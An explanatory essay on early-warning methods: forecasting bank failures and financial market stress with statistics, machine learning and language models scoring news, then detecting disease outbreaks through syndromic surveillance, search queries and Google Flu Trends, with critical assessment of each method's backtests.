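Researchers trying to predict the failure of individual banks have many more examples to work with. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, in *Failing Banks* (2025), assembled the accounts of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Their data cover thousands of failures, compared with the 30 crises in the BIS data.

Failing banks look much alike in every era. Their loan losses rise, their capital shrinks, and they pay more and more for funding from sources other than ordinary depositors. Simple ratios from public accounts can predict failures with high accuracy, even those that involved a run, which were common before the government insured deposits in the 1930s. Depositors mostly ran from banks that were already weak, so Correia and colleagues doubt that panic alone has often destroyed a healthy bank.

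A failing bank is easier to spot than a coming crisis partly because the warning signs appear closer to the event. Rising loan losses are an early stage of the failure itself, whereas the credit gap rises while borrowers are still repaying their loans and banks look profitable. A supervisor who waits for losses to appear in banks' accounts can still close or merge a few weak banks, but if hundreds deteriorate together, it is too late to restrain the lending that caused the losses.

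A bank's accounts also don't show when it will fail. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. It disclosed these losses in its annual report. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

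## Forecasting market stress days to months ahead from market data and news

Supervisors also want warnings weeks or months before markets seize up, which neither the credit gap nor a bank's accounts can provide. Because prices and news arrive every day, researchers at central banks have tried to use them to produce such warnings.

### What a stress index measures

A financial stress index combines many market measures into one number that rises when markets are under strain. Typical measures are how much prices swing, how much extra interest risky borrowers pay, and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. An analyst expresses each measure as a number of standard deviations from its average, then combines them. If three measures are one, three and two standard deviations above average, a simple mean gives an index of 2.

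The European Central Bank (ECB) uses an index called the CISS, which also accounts for whether different markets are moving together. Between 2005 and 2025 its median was 0.08 and its peak 0.90, so it stays near zero for long periods and then rises sharply.

A stress index jumps when the crisis arrives, because the data it combines change only once lenders are afraid and traders are selling. Stress tends to last, so a high index this month makes a high one next month more likely, but that doesn't help forecast the first bad month.

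Many indices also largely repeat the VIX, which measures how much option traders expect US share prices to swing over the next month. Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, point out that the indices of Goldman Sachs and the US Office of Financial Research track the VIX very closely, although it is one of their many inputs. An index that does this can miss trouble confined to one market.

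### Forecasting the worst tenth of outcomes

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS built separate indicators for three American markets: government bonds (Treasuries), foreign exchange, and the money markets where banks and companies borrow for short periods. The inputs include how long bond dealers take to answer a request for a price, gaps between the prices of assets that should cost the same, and the premium on loans between banks. For each market, principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the inputs that captures most of their joint movement. After the first three years, the researchers recalculated the weights every month using only past data. The foreign exchange indicator rose in 2015 and 2016 without a matching rise in the VIX.

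They then forecast several points of each indicator's distribution one to twelve months ahead, because supervisors care more about how bad things could get than about the average outcome. One of these points is the 90th percentile, the level that conditions should exceed only one month in ten. They score these forecasts with the quantile loss. For the 90th percentile, an outcome one point above the forecast has a loss of 0.9, and an outcome one point below it has a loss of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast a tenth of the time.

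The forecasts come from a random forest, the method that also did well on fiscal crises. Here each tree groups past months with similar conditions, and the forecast distribution is built from the outcomes that followed the months most like the present one. The 44 predictors included flows into and out of investment funds, Federal Reserve bond purchases, interest rates and expected volatility. The researchers fitted the model to 84 months of data and forecast the months after that, then moved the 84-month window forward by one month and repeated the process, which gave 153 forecasts at the one-month horizon.

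The benchmark was a simple model that used only the current values of the three indicators. A linear model with all 44 predictors fitted past data better than the benchmark but forecast worse, with an 18 per cent higher loss for Treasuries at twelve months. The random forest's loss for the 90th percentile of currency stress three months ahead was 27 per cent lower than the benchmark's. The random forest was also significantly better than the benchmark in money markets at horizons of two months or more, but not for Treasuries.

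These are respectable backtests, but they give no hit rate or false alarm rate, because nobody set a threshold for counting a forecast as a warning. A 27 per cent lower loss could come mostly from better estimates in ordinary months.

The tests also contain few crises. The 153 forecasts end in May 2024, so they start around September 2011, after the 2008 crisis. The only general market crisis they include is the pandemic panic of March 2020. By then, the 84-month window used to fit the model no longer included 2008. A forest of this kind bases its forecasts on outcomes in its training data, so in February 2020 it could not have forecast anything worse than the worst month of the previous seven years. Several predictors also come from research published between 2012 and 2023, so a forecaster in 2011 could hardly have chosen them.

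To find out what drove the forecasts, Aldasoro and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide a forecast among its predictors according to how much each one changes it, averaged over all combinations of the others. The forecasts relied heavily on stress that was already visible. The strongest predictor for money markets was their current state, and for currency markets it was the volatility that traders expected in the euro–dollar rate.

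### The gap between two prices of the euro

Another BIS team looked for signs of market stress in a single price. Suppose a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen. A euro should then cost 165 yen. If somebody offers 165.02, a trader can buy euros by way of dollars, sell them directly for yen and keep the difference. Normally such trades close the gap within seconds. If gaps grow, the traders who usually close them lack the money or are unwilling to take the risk, which is often a sign of wider strain.

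Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, measured the gap every minute, calculated its standard deviation for each day, and averaged that over 20 days. They tried to forecast this average for the 20-day period starting 60 business days later. They used more than 100 daily series as inputs, including the same kind of gap in other currencies, share prices, bond yields, and the prices of options and forward contracts.

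The forecasts come from a recurrent neural network, which processes the days in order and keeps a summary of earlier ones. A second network gives each input a weight that can change daily. These weights show which inputs mattered on a given day. They add up to one, and the model multiplies each input by its weight divided by the largest weight. If the three largest weights are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, for example, those inputs are multiplied by 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

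The researchers trained the system on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2024. The forecast rose before September 2022, when British pension funds had to sell government bonds quickly, and more clearly before the bank failures of March 2023. Before UBS took over Credit Suisse that month, the system gave more weight to a measure of euro liquidity and to the gap between the dollar, euro and Swiss franc, although none of its inputs directly concerned banks. But on 1 October 2022 a viral tweet had questioned the survival of a big bank, widely taken to be Credit Suisse, so the system may partly have picked up trouble that was already public. It did not forecast the start of the pandemic, even though those months were in its training data. Aquilina and colleagues think this is because the shock came from outside finance.

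The network looks better in the chart than in the formal comparison. Its errors were larger than those of a benchmark that in effect assumed the gap would be the same in three months as it was that day, both over the whole test period and on ten dates of market stress. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this and call the difference small, at 39 per cent of the standard deviation of the gap measure.

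They put more weight on a different test, which showed that the real gap tends to be high when the forecast is high. The forecasts explained 53 per cent of the variation and remained significant when the benchmark's forecasts were included. But the real gap moved only about 0.47 units for each unit the forecast moved, and the forecasts were also biased. A user would have to correct for both, and the correction comes from the test period itself, so nobody could have applied it in 2021.

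Aquilina and colleagues also write that users can be fairly confident in the model when it forecasts dysfunction. They did not count alarms, so no precision figure supports this. The ten stress dates fall into only six clusters, three of them in the four weeks around September 2022. The weights also changed a good deal in quiet periods, so they are doubtful as a warning on their own.

### From weights to news

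When the forecast rises, the weights can guide a language model's search of the news. Aquilina and colleagues tested this on the "Treasury tantrum" of October 2023, when American bond yields jumped. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 news items from the first half of July 2023, named four market measures with unusual signals, and asked which three developments a supervisor should monitor. The first one it listed related to the tantrum, which was still three months away.

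This would be impressive if the model's training data did not cover what happened in October. Aquilina and colleagues write that they chose the model because its training data ended in early 2023. That would be unusually early for a model that Google released in 2025, and if the date is wrong, the test proves little.

Even if the date is right, the prompt demanded exactly three developments, so the model would have named three dangers even in a calm month. The team did not test the method on a quiet period or run the same search without the network's hints. In a separate experiment, a language model without hints read the news of 1 August 2024 and picked out the risk that a stronger yen would force investors to unwind trades funded in yen. Such unwinding contributed to the turmoil of 5 August, so the news alone may have been enough. Aquilina and colleagues present that experiment as an illustration,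 not a formal test.

### Scoring a million newspaper articles

The ECB's 2026 SPOT indicator uses only news as input. SPOT stands for the severity and probability of triggers, the events that could set off a crisis in an already vulnerable system. In *A SPOT in the dark*, Kellner, Lang and colleagues applied OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 1,065,164 *Financial Times* articles published between January 2005 and May 2026.

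The model first discarded articles that were not mainly about economics or finance, 39 per cent of the total. It then discarded 78 per cent of the rest because they did not point to an event that could severely harm the euro area's economy or financial system within 1 to 12 months. For the remaining 146,170 articles, it rated the probability and severity of the harm from 0 to 3, estimated when it would come, and classified its source, such as financial markets, geopolitics or government budgets.

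The indicator is the average of probability times severity over all *N* economic articles in a month, with articles that describe no trigger counting as zero:

$$\text{SPOT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i \times S_i$$

If 25 of 100 articles describe a trigger and each scores 2 for both probability and severity, SPOT is 1.0, close to its actual average of 1.06. If 35 articles describe a trigger, and 15 of them score 3 on both while the rest still score 2, SPOT is 2.15, near its highest quarterly value of 2.22. Kellner and colleagues smooth the series over three months.

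SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 crisis, the euro debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its breakdown of the sources of stress was sensible, with financial markets dominant in 2008 and geopolitics in 2022. This makes it more informative than the CISS, which measures market stress but not its causes.

Kellner and colleagues also write that SPOT increases ahead of major events, but their own comparison suggests that it mostly moves with other indicators. Its correlation with the CISS is 0.75 and is strongest within the same quarter, rather than when SPOT is compared with later values of the CISS. One of their sample articles shows why. It reported on 3 April 2025 that President Trump's tariffs had caused a $2.5 trillion fall on Wall Street, and the model gave it the highest scores for probability and severity. The article does point to future harm, but the shock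 was already obvious by then. A weekly version of SPOT rose earlier at the start of several crises but was noisier.

Kellner and colleagues tested whether adding SPOT improved a "growth-at-risk" model, which estimates how bad the worst tenth of outcomes for economic growth could be. The benchmark model included current growth and an indicator of financial vulnerability. Adding SPOT reduced the forecast loss by more than 6 per cent one quarter ahead and 10 per cent one year ahead, more than the CISS or standard indices of geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty did. Letting SPOT's effect grow when vulnerability was high increased the reduction by about two percentage points, which fits the idea that a trigger does more damage in a fragile system.

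These percentages measure how well the model fits the data it was estimated on, and almost any additional variable improves such a fit. The ranking against rival indicators is more informative because they all had the same advantage. But the worst tenth of 20 years of quarterly data is only eight observations per country, and the bad quarters fell at much the same time across Europe. Kellner and colleagues repeated the exercise without the pandemic years and with the worst quarter of outcomes instead of the worst tenth, and the ranking barely changed. This is a fair check, but every version includes the same two financial crises.

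### What the language model already knows

Training data that describe later events can distort a language model's backtest, a problem that older methods lack. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, or leakage. GPT-4o-mini's training data, for example, run to October 2023. When asked to rate an August 2007 article about a French bank freezing three investment funds, the model may score the danger as severe because its training data also cover the crisis that followed. The problem resembles the use of revised economic figures in a backtest, but it is harder to remove because nobody can limit the model to what it would have learned by 2007.

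In defence of their method, Kellner and colleagues note that they asked the model to classify what an article states, not to forecast, and told it to use only the article and no outside knowledge. The instruction does not remove that knowledge from the model, and they concede that a prompt cannot fully rule out leakage.

The most interesting check for hindsight compares GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, whose training data end later. If hindsight affected the verdicts, the two models should disagree more about articles published between the two cut-off dates, because only GPT-5-mini's training data could include the outcomes. The models gave the same verdict on 83.5 per cent of articles from before the first cut-off, 82.5 per cent of those between the two and 82.9 per cent of those after the second.

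The check is a weak test for hindsight. Both models were trained on data that include the outcome of the 2008 crisis, so their agreement about articles from that time is no evidence against hindsight. None of the four crises that SPOT is supposed to have caught fell between the models' training cut-offs. The agreement rate is also a crude measure that would barely change if the models were biased on a few crisis articles. GPT-4o-mini found triggers in 24.2 per cent of a test sample and GPT-5-mini in 10.8 per cent, so they would agree on about 70 per cent of articles by chance and could agree on at most 87 per cent.

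Events after October 2023 provide better evidence, because they came after GPT-4o-mini's training data ends. SPOT rose during the trade tensions of 2025 and jumped in spring 2026 with the war in the Middle East, so it can detect danger in the news without hindsight. Both events were already making headlines when SPOT rose, so these rises do not show whether it gives advance warning.

The gap between 24.2 and 10.8 per cent also matters in practice. Another model, GPT-4o, found triggers in only 7.8 per cent of the articles. The models' results rose and fell similarly, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.88 between the ECB's version and the others, but their levels differed. If the ECB switched models without re-rating all the old articles, the risk would seem to drop suddenly.

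### Different crashes, different winners

A small study by an independent researcher shows how badly a pattern learned from share prices in one period can fail in the next. *Systemic Risk Radar* (Neela, 2025) treated 44 shares and sector funds as a network, linking any two whose prices had moved closely together or in opposite directions over the past seven days. A graph neural network, which combines each share's data with those of its neighbours, then estimated the risk of a large fall in the following weeks. Neela compared it with a logit and a random forest that did not use the links.

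| Period | Logit AUC | Random forest AUC | Graph network AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 2006–2011 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Four of the six AUCs are worse than chance. The logit had the highest AUC in both periods, but only 0.46 in the first. The graph network had the best precision and accuracy in the first period, and the random forest had the best in the second. The graph network caught every crisis case in both periods only because it flagged every case, so its 82 per cent precision in the second period is the share of cases that were crises. Nearly every case in the test on the pandemic years counted as a crisis, so the AUC there is meaningless.

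Neela calls the evidence preliminary but still concludes that the network structure gives useful early warnings. These figures do not support that conclusion, though they do not rule it out either. The models were trained on the first 80 per cent of each period and tested on the rest, so the test for 2006 to 2011 would have begun in late 2010, two years after Lehman Brothers failed.

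## Spotting outbreaks in clinic and laboratory counts

Outbreaks are far more common than financial crises, so health departments can check their alarms against real outbreaks every year. Their task is also simpler than forecasting a market, since they only need to recognise that more people than usual are already ill.

Syndromic surveillance means counting patients' symptoms without waiting for a diagnosis. A laboratory may need days to identify an infection, and most people with diarrhoea never have a test. But an emergency department records each patient's complaint on arrival. A computer can sort these records into syndromes, such as vomiting or fever, and compare each one's daily total with the usual number.

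Health departments also count helpline calls, school absences and sales of medicines. Balter, Weiss and colleagues write in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* that Milwaukee discovered its 1993 outbreak of the waterborne parasite *Cryptosporidium* through widespread absences and a jump in sales of diarrhoea medicine. Later tests on past data suggested that such counts could have revealed waterborne outbreaks weeks earlier. The anthrax letters of 2001 led to much more funding for this monitoring, because the diseases a terrorist might spread tend to begin with vague symptoms.

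The main American tool is ESSENCE. Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, trace it to a collaboration between a university laboratory and an army research institute that began shortly before 2000. Its software corrects some misspellings in patients' complaints and sorts the complaints into categories, placing "nausea", for example, under gastrointestinal illness. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, adopted it for the National Syndromic Surveillance Program. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85 per cent of American emergency departments now send data to the program, often within 24 hours of a visit.

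England began monitoring patient contacts in 1999, with weekly faxes that counted "cold or flu" calls to a telephone helpline. Its service now covers more than 200,000 contacts a day (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024, *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*).

### The detection rules

The simplest rules come from CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS). CDC designed it for short events with little past data, such as the Olympic Games, but many health departments adopted it for everyday use after 2001. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) gives the formulas. The C1 rule works like the z in the invented cholera district, but it uses the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days. It triggers an alarm when the result is above 3.

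Suppose a hospital had 18, 22, 19, 25, 21, 17 and 18 visits for vomiting in the past week. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation 2.83, so the limit is 20 + 3 × 2.83, or 28.5. If there are 31 such visits the next day, C1 is 3.9 and triggers an alarm.

C1 can miss a slowly growing outbreak because the early cases enter its baseline. Suppose visits instead rise to 24, 27 and then 31 over three days. By the third day, the previous seven days have a mean of 21.6 and a standard deviation of 3.8, so C1 is only 2.5 and raises no alarm. C2 leaves the two days before the one being tested out of its baseline, so it compares the 31 with the original week, which again gives 3.9 and an alarm.

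The C3 rule takes the last three C2 values, subtracts 1 from each, ignores negative results and adds up the rest. It triggers an alarm if the total is above 2. C2 values of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 on three successive days give 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9, or 2.4, which triggers an alarm even though no single day reached the C2 limit of 3.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, extends this idea to any number of days:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

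Here *x* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value, and *k* is usually about one half. With *k* at one half, if the count is 1.4 standard deviations above its expected value every day, the sum grows from zero by 0.9 a day and passes a threshold of 4 on the fifth day. On ordinary days the sum falls back towards zero. Fricker and colleagues calculate the expected value from the past few weeks, allowing for the day of the week.

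None of these short baselines can tell a winter outbreak from the normal start of winter. The Farrington method, which English authorities use on weekly laboratory reports, handles this by fitting a trend and a seasonal pattern to about five years of data. It gives less weight to weeks with unusually high counts, since past outbreaks would otherwise raise the baseline and hide new ones. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give the score that decides whether to raise an alarm:

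$$X = \frac{y-\mu}{U-\mu}$$

Here *y* is the current count, *μ* the expected count and *U* the upper limit of what is plausible without an outbreak. If the expected count of salmonella cases is 12, the upper limit is 20 and 22 cases are reported, *X* is 10/8, or 1.25. A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm.

### How many false alarms to expect

With a limit of three standard deviations, each count has a 0.00135 chance of raising a false alarm when there is no outbreak. In a hypothetical example, 100 districts reporting weekly would raise about seven false alarms a year, while a health department that checks 500 series every day can expect about 246 (500 × 365 × 0.00135).

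A seven-day baseline produces many more false alarms, because seven days are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. When the estimate is too low by chance, an ordinary day's count can exceed the limit. Even if counts are independent and normally distributed, the C1 rule triggers an alarm on about 1.5 per cent of quiet days, or about 2,800 times a year across the 500 series.

Real counts also vary with weekdays, holidays and seasons. Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, built these patterns into artificial data. In the series without outbreaks, C1 flagged 2.8 per cent of days. At that rate, the 500 series would produce about 5,100 false alarms a year, or 14 a day.

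ESSENCE users can shorten the list of alerts with a summary that limits the expected share of false ones. Burkom and colleagues report that successful users never base a public health response on an alert alone.

### Tests with simulated outbreaks

Most comparisons of these rules add invented outbreaks to artificial counts, so the researchers know when each one began. Hutwagner and colleagues counted an outbreak as detected if a rule flagged any of its days. By this measure, C1 detected 60 per cent of outbreaks, C2 71 per cent and C3 82 per cent. They concluded that short baselines do as well as methods that need five years of data. But a rule that flagged 4.8 per cent of days at random, C3's rate in the data without outbreaks, would detect 39 per cent of ten-day outbreaks by the same measure.

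Because the rules also differed in how often they gave false alarms, Fricker and colleagues adjusted every threshold until all the methods gave false alarms equally often. The CUSUM then did significantly better than C1, C2 and C3 in all their scenarios, and they recommended replacing the three rules with it. *Assessing the Early Aberration Reporting System's Ability* (Hagen, Fricker and colleagues, 2011) found that standard EARS also did poorly compared with a CUSUM on real clinic data from the 2009 influenza pandemic.

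In the largest comparison, *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) tested 21 methods on 231,000 simulated series of weekly counts. Precision in the table is calculated per week, not per outbreak.

| Method | Quiet weeks with an alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in first week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
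| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% | 21.2% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 57.1% | 25.1% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 24.7% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% | 9.5% |

The CUSUM performs very poorly here because Bédubourg and Le Strat used default settings, whereas Fricker and colleagues had tuned its threshold. A method's settings can therefore matter more than its formula. In the simulation, 6.2 per cent of weeks belonged to an outbreak. Outbreaks are likely to be rarer in everyday use, so precision would probably be lower.

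Noufaily and colleagues compared the Farrington method with RAMMIE, the regression method England uses on its daily syndromic data. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. Farrington raised false alarms on 1.9 per cent of days without an outbreak, compared with 4.7 per cent for RAMMIE, partly because it ran on seven-day totals. These totals smooth out noise, but they also smooth out the beginning of an outbreak.

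Small health systems have more difficulty detecting outbreaks. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, an evaluation of the Solomon Islands' network of sentinel clinics, found that the network's algorithm detected 11.8 per cent of small simulated outbreaks and 40.5 per cent of very large ones, with a false alert rate of 10.8 per cent.

### How many real alarms mattered

New York City's health department reviewed every stomach-illness alarm from its system for monitoring emergency department visits between November 2001 and August 2004. Balter and colleagues counted 236 alarms, about one every four days. Ninety-eight were citywide, and 73 of them came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus. One citywide rise, after the blackout of August 2003, probably reflected a real increase in illness. The other 138 alarms were for clusters around a hospital or postcode, and the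 department could not link any of them to an outbreak.

During the same period the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had learned of in other ways. The system had detected none of them. In 36 of them, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department. In others, the hospital was not part of the system, patients arrived over several weeks, or staff logged a whole group under a label such as "school incident".

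One school outbreak affected 150 children, 65 of whom went to the same emergency department, where a doctor reported it the same day. That hospital did not send data to the system, so the researchers obtained its records and reran the analysis. They found six diarrhoea cases in the school's postcode, against an expected 0.2. The cluster was statistically significant, but 24 others in the review ranked higher, so staff would probably have ignored it. A separate analysis of children aged 5 to 17 gave a much clearer signal, but running the analysis for four age groups and three definitions of stomach illness would have added 296 alarms a year.

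Following up an alarm can also take too long to help control the outbreak. In February 2004 the city counted 1,803 vomiting cases over two days, when it expected 1,487. Staff sent out 20 specimen kits and got ten back, but the results confirming norovirus arrived more than five weeks later.

England screens its alarms more systematically. An analyst scores each one and passes the most worrying to a consultant epidemiologist, who decides whether to issue an alert, keep monitoring or do nothing. In *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019) examined all 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015. Only 62 led to an alert and 380 to monitoring, so more than 99 per cent led to no action. The service accepts a high rate of false alarms to avoid missing outbreaks, so most of these were not software errors.

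Health departments elsewhere act more readily. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* found that Ontario's local health units reported some public health action after 946 of 1,969 respiratory alerts (48 per cent). But the definition of action was broad, and the units sometimes reported acting on alerts they had judged not to need a response.

### Finding an outbreak before doctors do

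Outbreaks of severe illness are easier to detect than outbreaks of stomach bugs, because most of those affected end up in hospital. In *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues (2010) tested detection software on past records of 290,762 Dutch hospital admissions for pneumonia and similar infections between 1999 and 2006. The software drew circles of many sizes around every postcode and searched for circles with more recent cases than the usual distribution of cases would predict.

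It found 35 clusters in almost eight years, few enough for staff to investigate them all. Two were the large outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia caused by waterborne bacteria, that the researchers were using as a test. Another 21 coincided with local influenza or a common childhood respiratory virus, and 11 had no clear cause. One was a clerical error that recorded a single patient as 28 people.

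In the 1999 outbreak, which infected 188 visitors to a flower show and killed 21, the daily analysis gave a signal two days before the official alarm. In the 2006 outbreak, the signal came three days after the alarm. The two-day lead may be overstated, because the researchers used diagnoses from completed hospital records and assumed that doctors would have classified patients the same way on the day of admission.

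A study of influenza-like illness found that ESSENCE was 1 to 3 days late in detecting outbreaks. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a systematic review, reports that ESSENCE had a hit rate of 71.4 per cent and a precision of 31.8 per cent. The study concluded that the system was useful for following the influenza season but not for warning of a new disease.

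Laboratory counts are slower than symptom counts but much easier to interpret. In a hospital, even a few cases of a rare resistant bacterium stand out because the baseline is near zero. In another backtest, *Lean back and wait for the alarm* tested six algorithms on real hospital outbreaks, and five flagged the start of all seven sporadic outbreaks.

### Machine learning as a filter

Lake and colleagues tested whether a computer could do some of the screening of alarms in England. Their best classifier, naive Bayes, calculates how often each feature of an alarm, such as its size or region, occurs among alarms that led to an alert, to monitoring or to nothing. It then combines these frequencies as if the features were independent.

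The classifier marked 864 of the 67,505 alarms as needing an alert or monitoring. These included 365 of the 442 that the epidemiologists had chosen, a recall of 82.6 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 99.1 per cent, while labelling every alarm "no action" would have scored 99.3 per cent.

The classifier would also save less work than expected from these numbers, because its inputs included the analyst's scores and whether the analyst had called in a consultant, which was the most informative feature. The software was therefore partly repeating a human judgement. Lake and colleagues recommend using it to support decisions and train new analysts. They also note that a new disease may have no precedent in the training data.

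### Measuring size and spread, and reassuring officials

These systems have been useful mostly for showing how large a known problem is. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, English data showed early activity in poor districts of Birmingham and then its spread across the country. Connecticut doctors do not have to report norovirus, so the state uses emergency department counts as its main measure of stomach illness, according to the *Evaluation Of The Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* (2022). The same evaluation found that these counts tend to be low when bacterial infections are high, so they would be a poor guide to a salmonella outbreak.

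Normal counts can also be useful. After an oil depot at Buncefield, north of London, exploded in 2005 and sent smoke over south-east England, counts of helpline calls and doctors' visits reassured officials that the smoke was not making large numbers of people ill, according to Elliot and colleagues. New York used its system in the same way during the anthrax attacks and the 2004 Republican convention.

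Health departments can also use ESSENCE to search for single cases. In June 2018 the health department of Maricopa County, Arizona, searched for signs of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a dangerous tick-borne infection, and found a child's record. The department called the hospital, which reversed a medication decision that might have been fatal. C1 or a CUSUM could not have found the case because no count was unusual.

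### Changes to American reporting in 2025 and 2026

The United States has been expanding its data collection. CDC's *PHDS Progress Highlights* reports that at least 90 per cent of emergency departments send data in 38 states, and CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets a national target of 86 per cent. The program is also adding data on all hospital admissions, according to CDC's *Inpatient Hospital Data Helps Prepare Our Nation for Rapid Response*. These data could help detect severe local outbreaks like those the Dutch study found, but each new hospital also raises the counts, which can look like an outbreak until the baseline adjusts.

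CDC scheduled a larger technical change for May 2026 through the summer, to move the program's data processing to the agency-wide One CDC Data Platform. It said it had no plans to discontinue ESSENCE and that health departments would see the same data as before. Reports of confirmed cases of notifiable diseases are moving to the same platform. CDC therefore planned to publish the final annual figures for 2024 and 2025 together in 2026, while continuing its weekly reports, according to its *About Surveillance Updates*.

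Changing software can disrupt an early-warning system if the new software sorts or filters records differently, because the counts then change even if people's health has not. England has been through 13 versions of its systems and data providers in 25 years, and Elliot and colleagues say this makes long-term comparisons difficult. CDC promised each health department a detailed comparison of how the old and new systems processed that department's data.

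## Estimating disease from search queries and sewage

Many people with flu never see a doctor, so clinic counts leave them out. Some of them still look up their symptoms online, and many infected people shed traces of a virus into the sewers. Search queries and sewage are used as proxies, which stand in for the number of sick people because they are quicker or easier to measure. But the relationship between a proxy and the disease can change without anyone noticing.

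### How Google chose its flu searches

In 2008 the CDC published the weekly share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, with a lag of one to two weeks. Google Flu Trends, launched that November, tried to estimate the same share within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They counted how often Americans typed each of the 50 million most common queries in each week from 2003 to 2008, then divided each count by all searches in the same place that week.

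Then they tested every query separately in nine regions, 450 million fits in all, to see how closely it followed the CDC's figures. They ranked the queries by their average correlation and found that adding up the top 45 gave the best estimates. All 45 had some connection with flu, but 19 of the next 55 had none, including searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in the flu season. When they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations", the estimates became much worse.

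The final model had only two parameters:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

*P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and *Q* is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries. The model's estimates had an average correlation with CDC's figures of 0.90 for the weeks used to build the model and 0.97 for 42 later weeks that Ginsberg and colleagues had set aside.

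The 42 weeks were a proper out-of-sample test, but they covered only one more ordinary winter. If each of 50 million candidate queries had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by coincidence, about 50 would match. Ginsberg and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a query to fit all nine regions. But every epidemic in their data came in the usual season, so they could not learn from it how the queries would behave at another time of year. They also warned that a panic among healthy people or the recall of a flu medicine could inflate the estimates, and that the system was no replacement for ordinary surveillance.

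### The missed pandemic and the overestimates

A new H1N1 influenza virus reached the United States in spring 2009, a few months after Google Flu Trends launched. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reported that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7 per cent of doctor visits in the spring wave, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5 per cent. Google's estimates captured 3 per cent of the wave's illness above the seasonal baseline.

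Staff from Google and CDC reported in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) that the model's correlation with CDC's figures in the spring wave was 0.29. Almost half of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and the common misspelling "pnumonia", and people searched for these less than the model assumed. Google released a new version that September with about 160 queries, mostly on symptoms. Its correlation for the spring wave was 0.95, but Google had used that wave to build it. The autumn wave was therefore the real test, and the new version did well, estimating a peak of 7.1 per cent against CDC's 7.7.

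Later, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to the start of September 2013. At the peak of the 2012/13 season, Google estimated that 10.6 per cent of visits were for flu-like illness, while CDC measured 6.1 per cent. Olson and colleagues found that Google also put the start of that season eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late. Yet its estimates explained 90 per cent of the weekly variation in CDC's figures over the season. Google had chosen its queries by their correlation with CDC's figures, a measure that could hardly detect consistent overestimation because doubling every estimate leaves a correlation unchanged.

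Alarming news coverage of the 2012/13 season, which many people blamed, may have sent healthy people to the search engine, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. Google had also changed the search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. The evidence that they did is circumstantial, and outsiders could not test this explanation properly because Google never released its raw data.

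### Beaten by last week's figure

A forecaster could also have used CDC's figure for the previous week as the estimate for the current one. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) compared this rule with Google Flu Trends from 2009 to 2015. Google's typical error was 2.2 times as large as the rule's over the whole period and 4.5 times as large in 2012/13. In 2014/15, after two more revisions of its model, Google's error was 30 per cent smaller than the rule's.

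Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, suggest that critics may have been a little too harsh. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports arrive, so officials at the time had only a rough first version to compare with Google's estimate. Outside the 2012/13 season, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first version, but Google published almost a week earlier. In 2012/13, Google's error was 33 times the CDC's.

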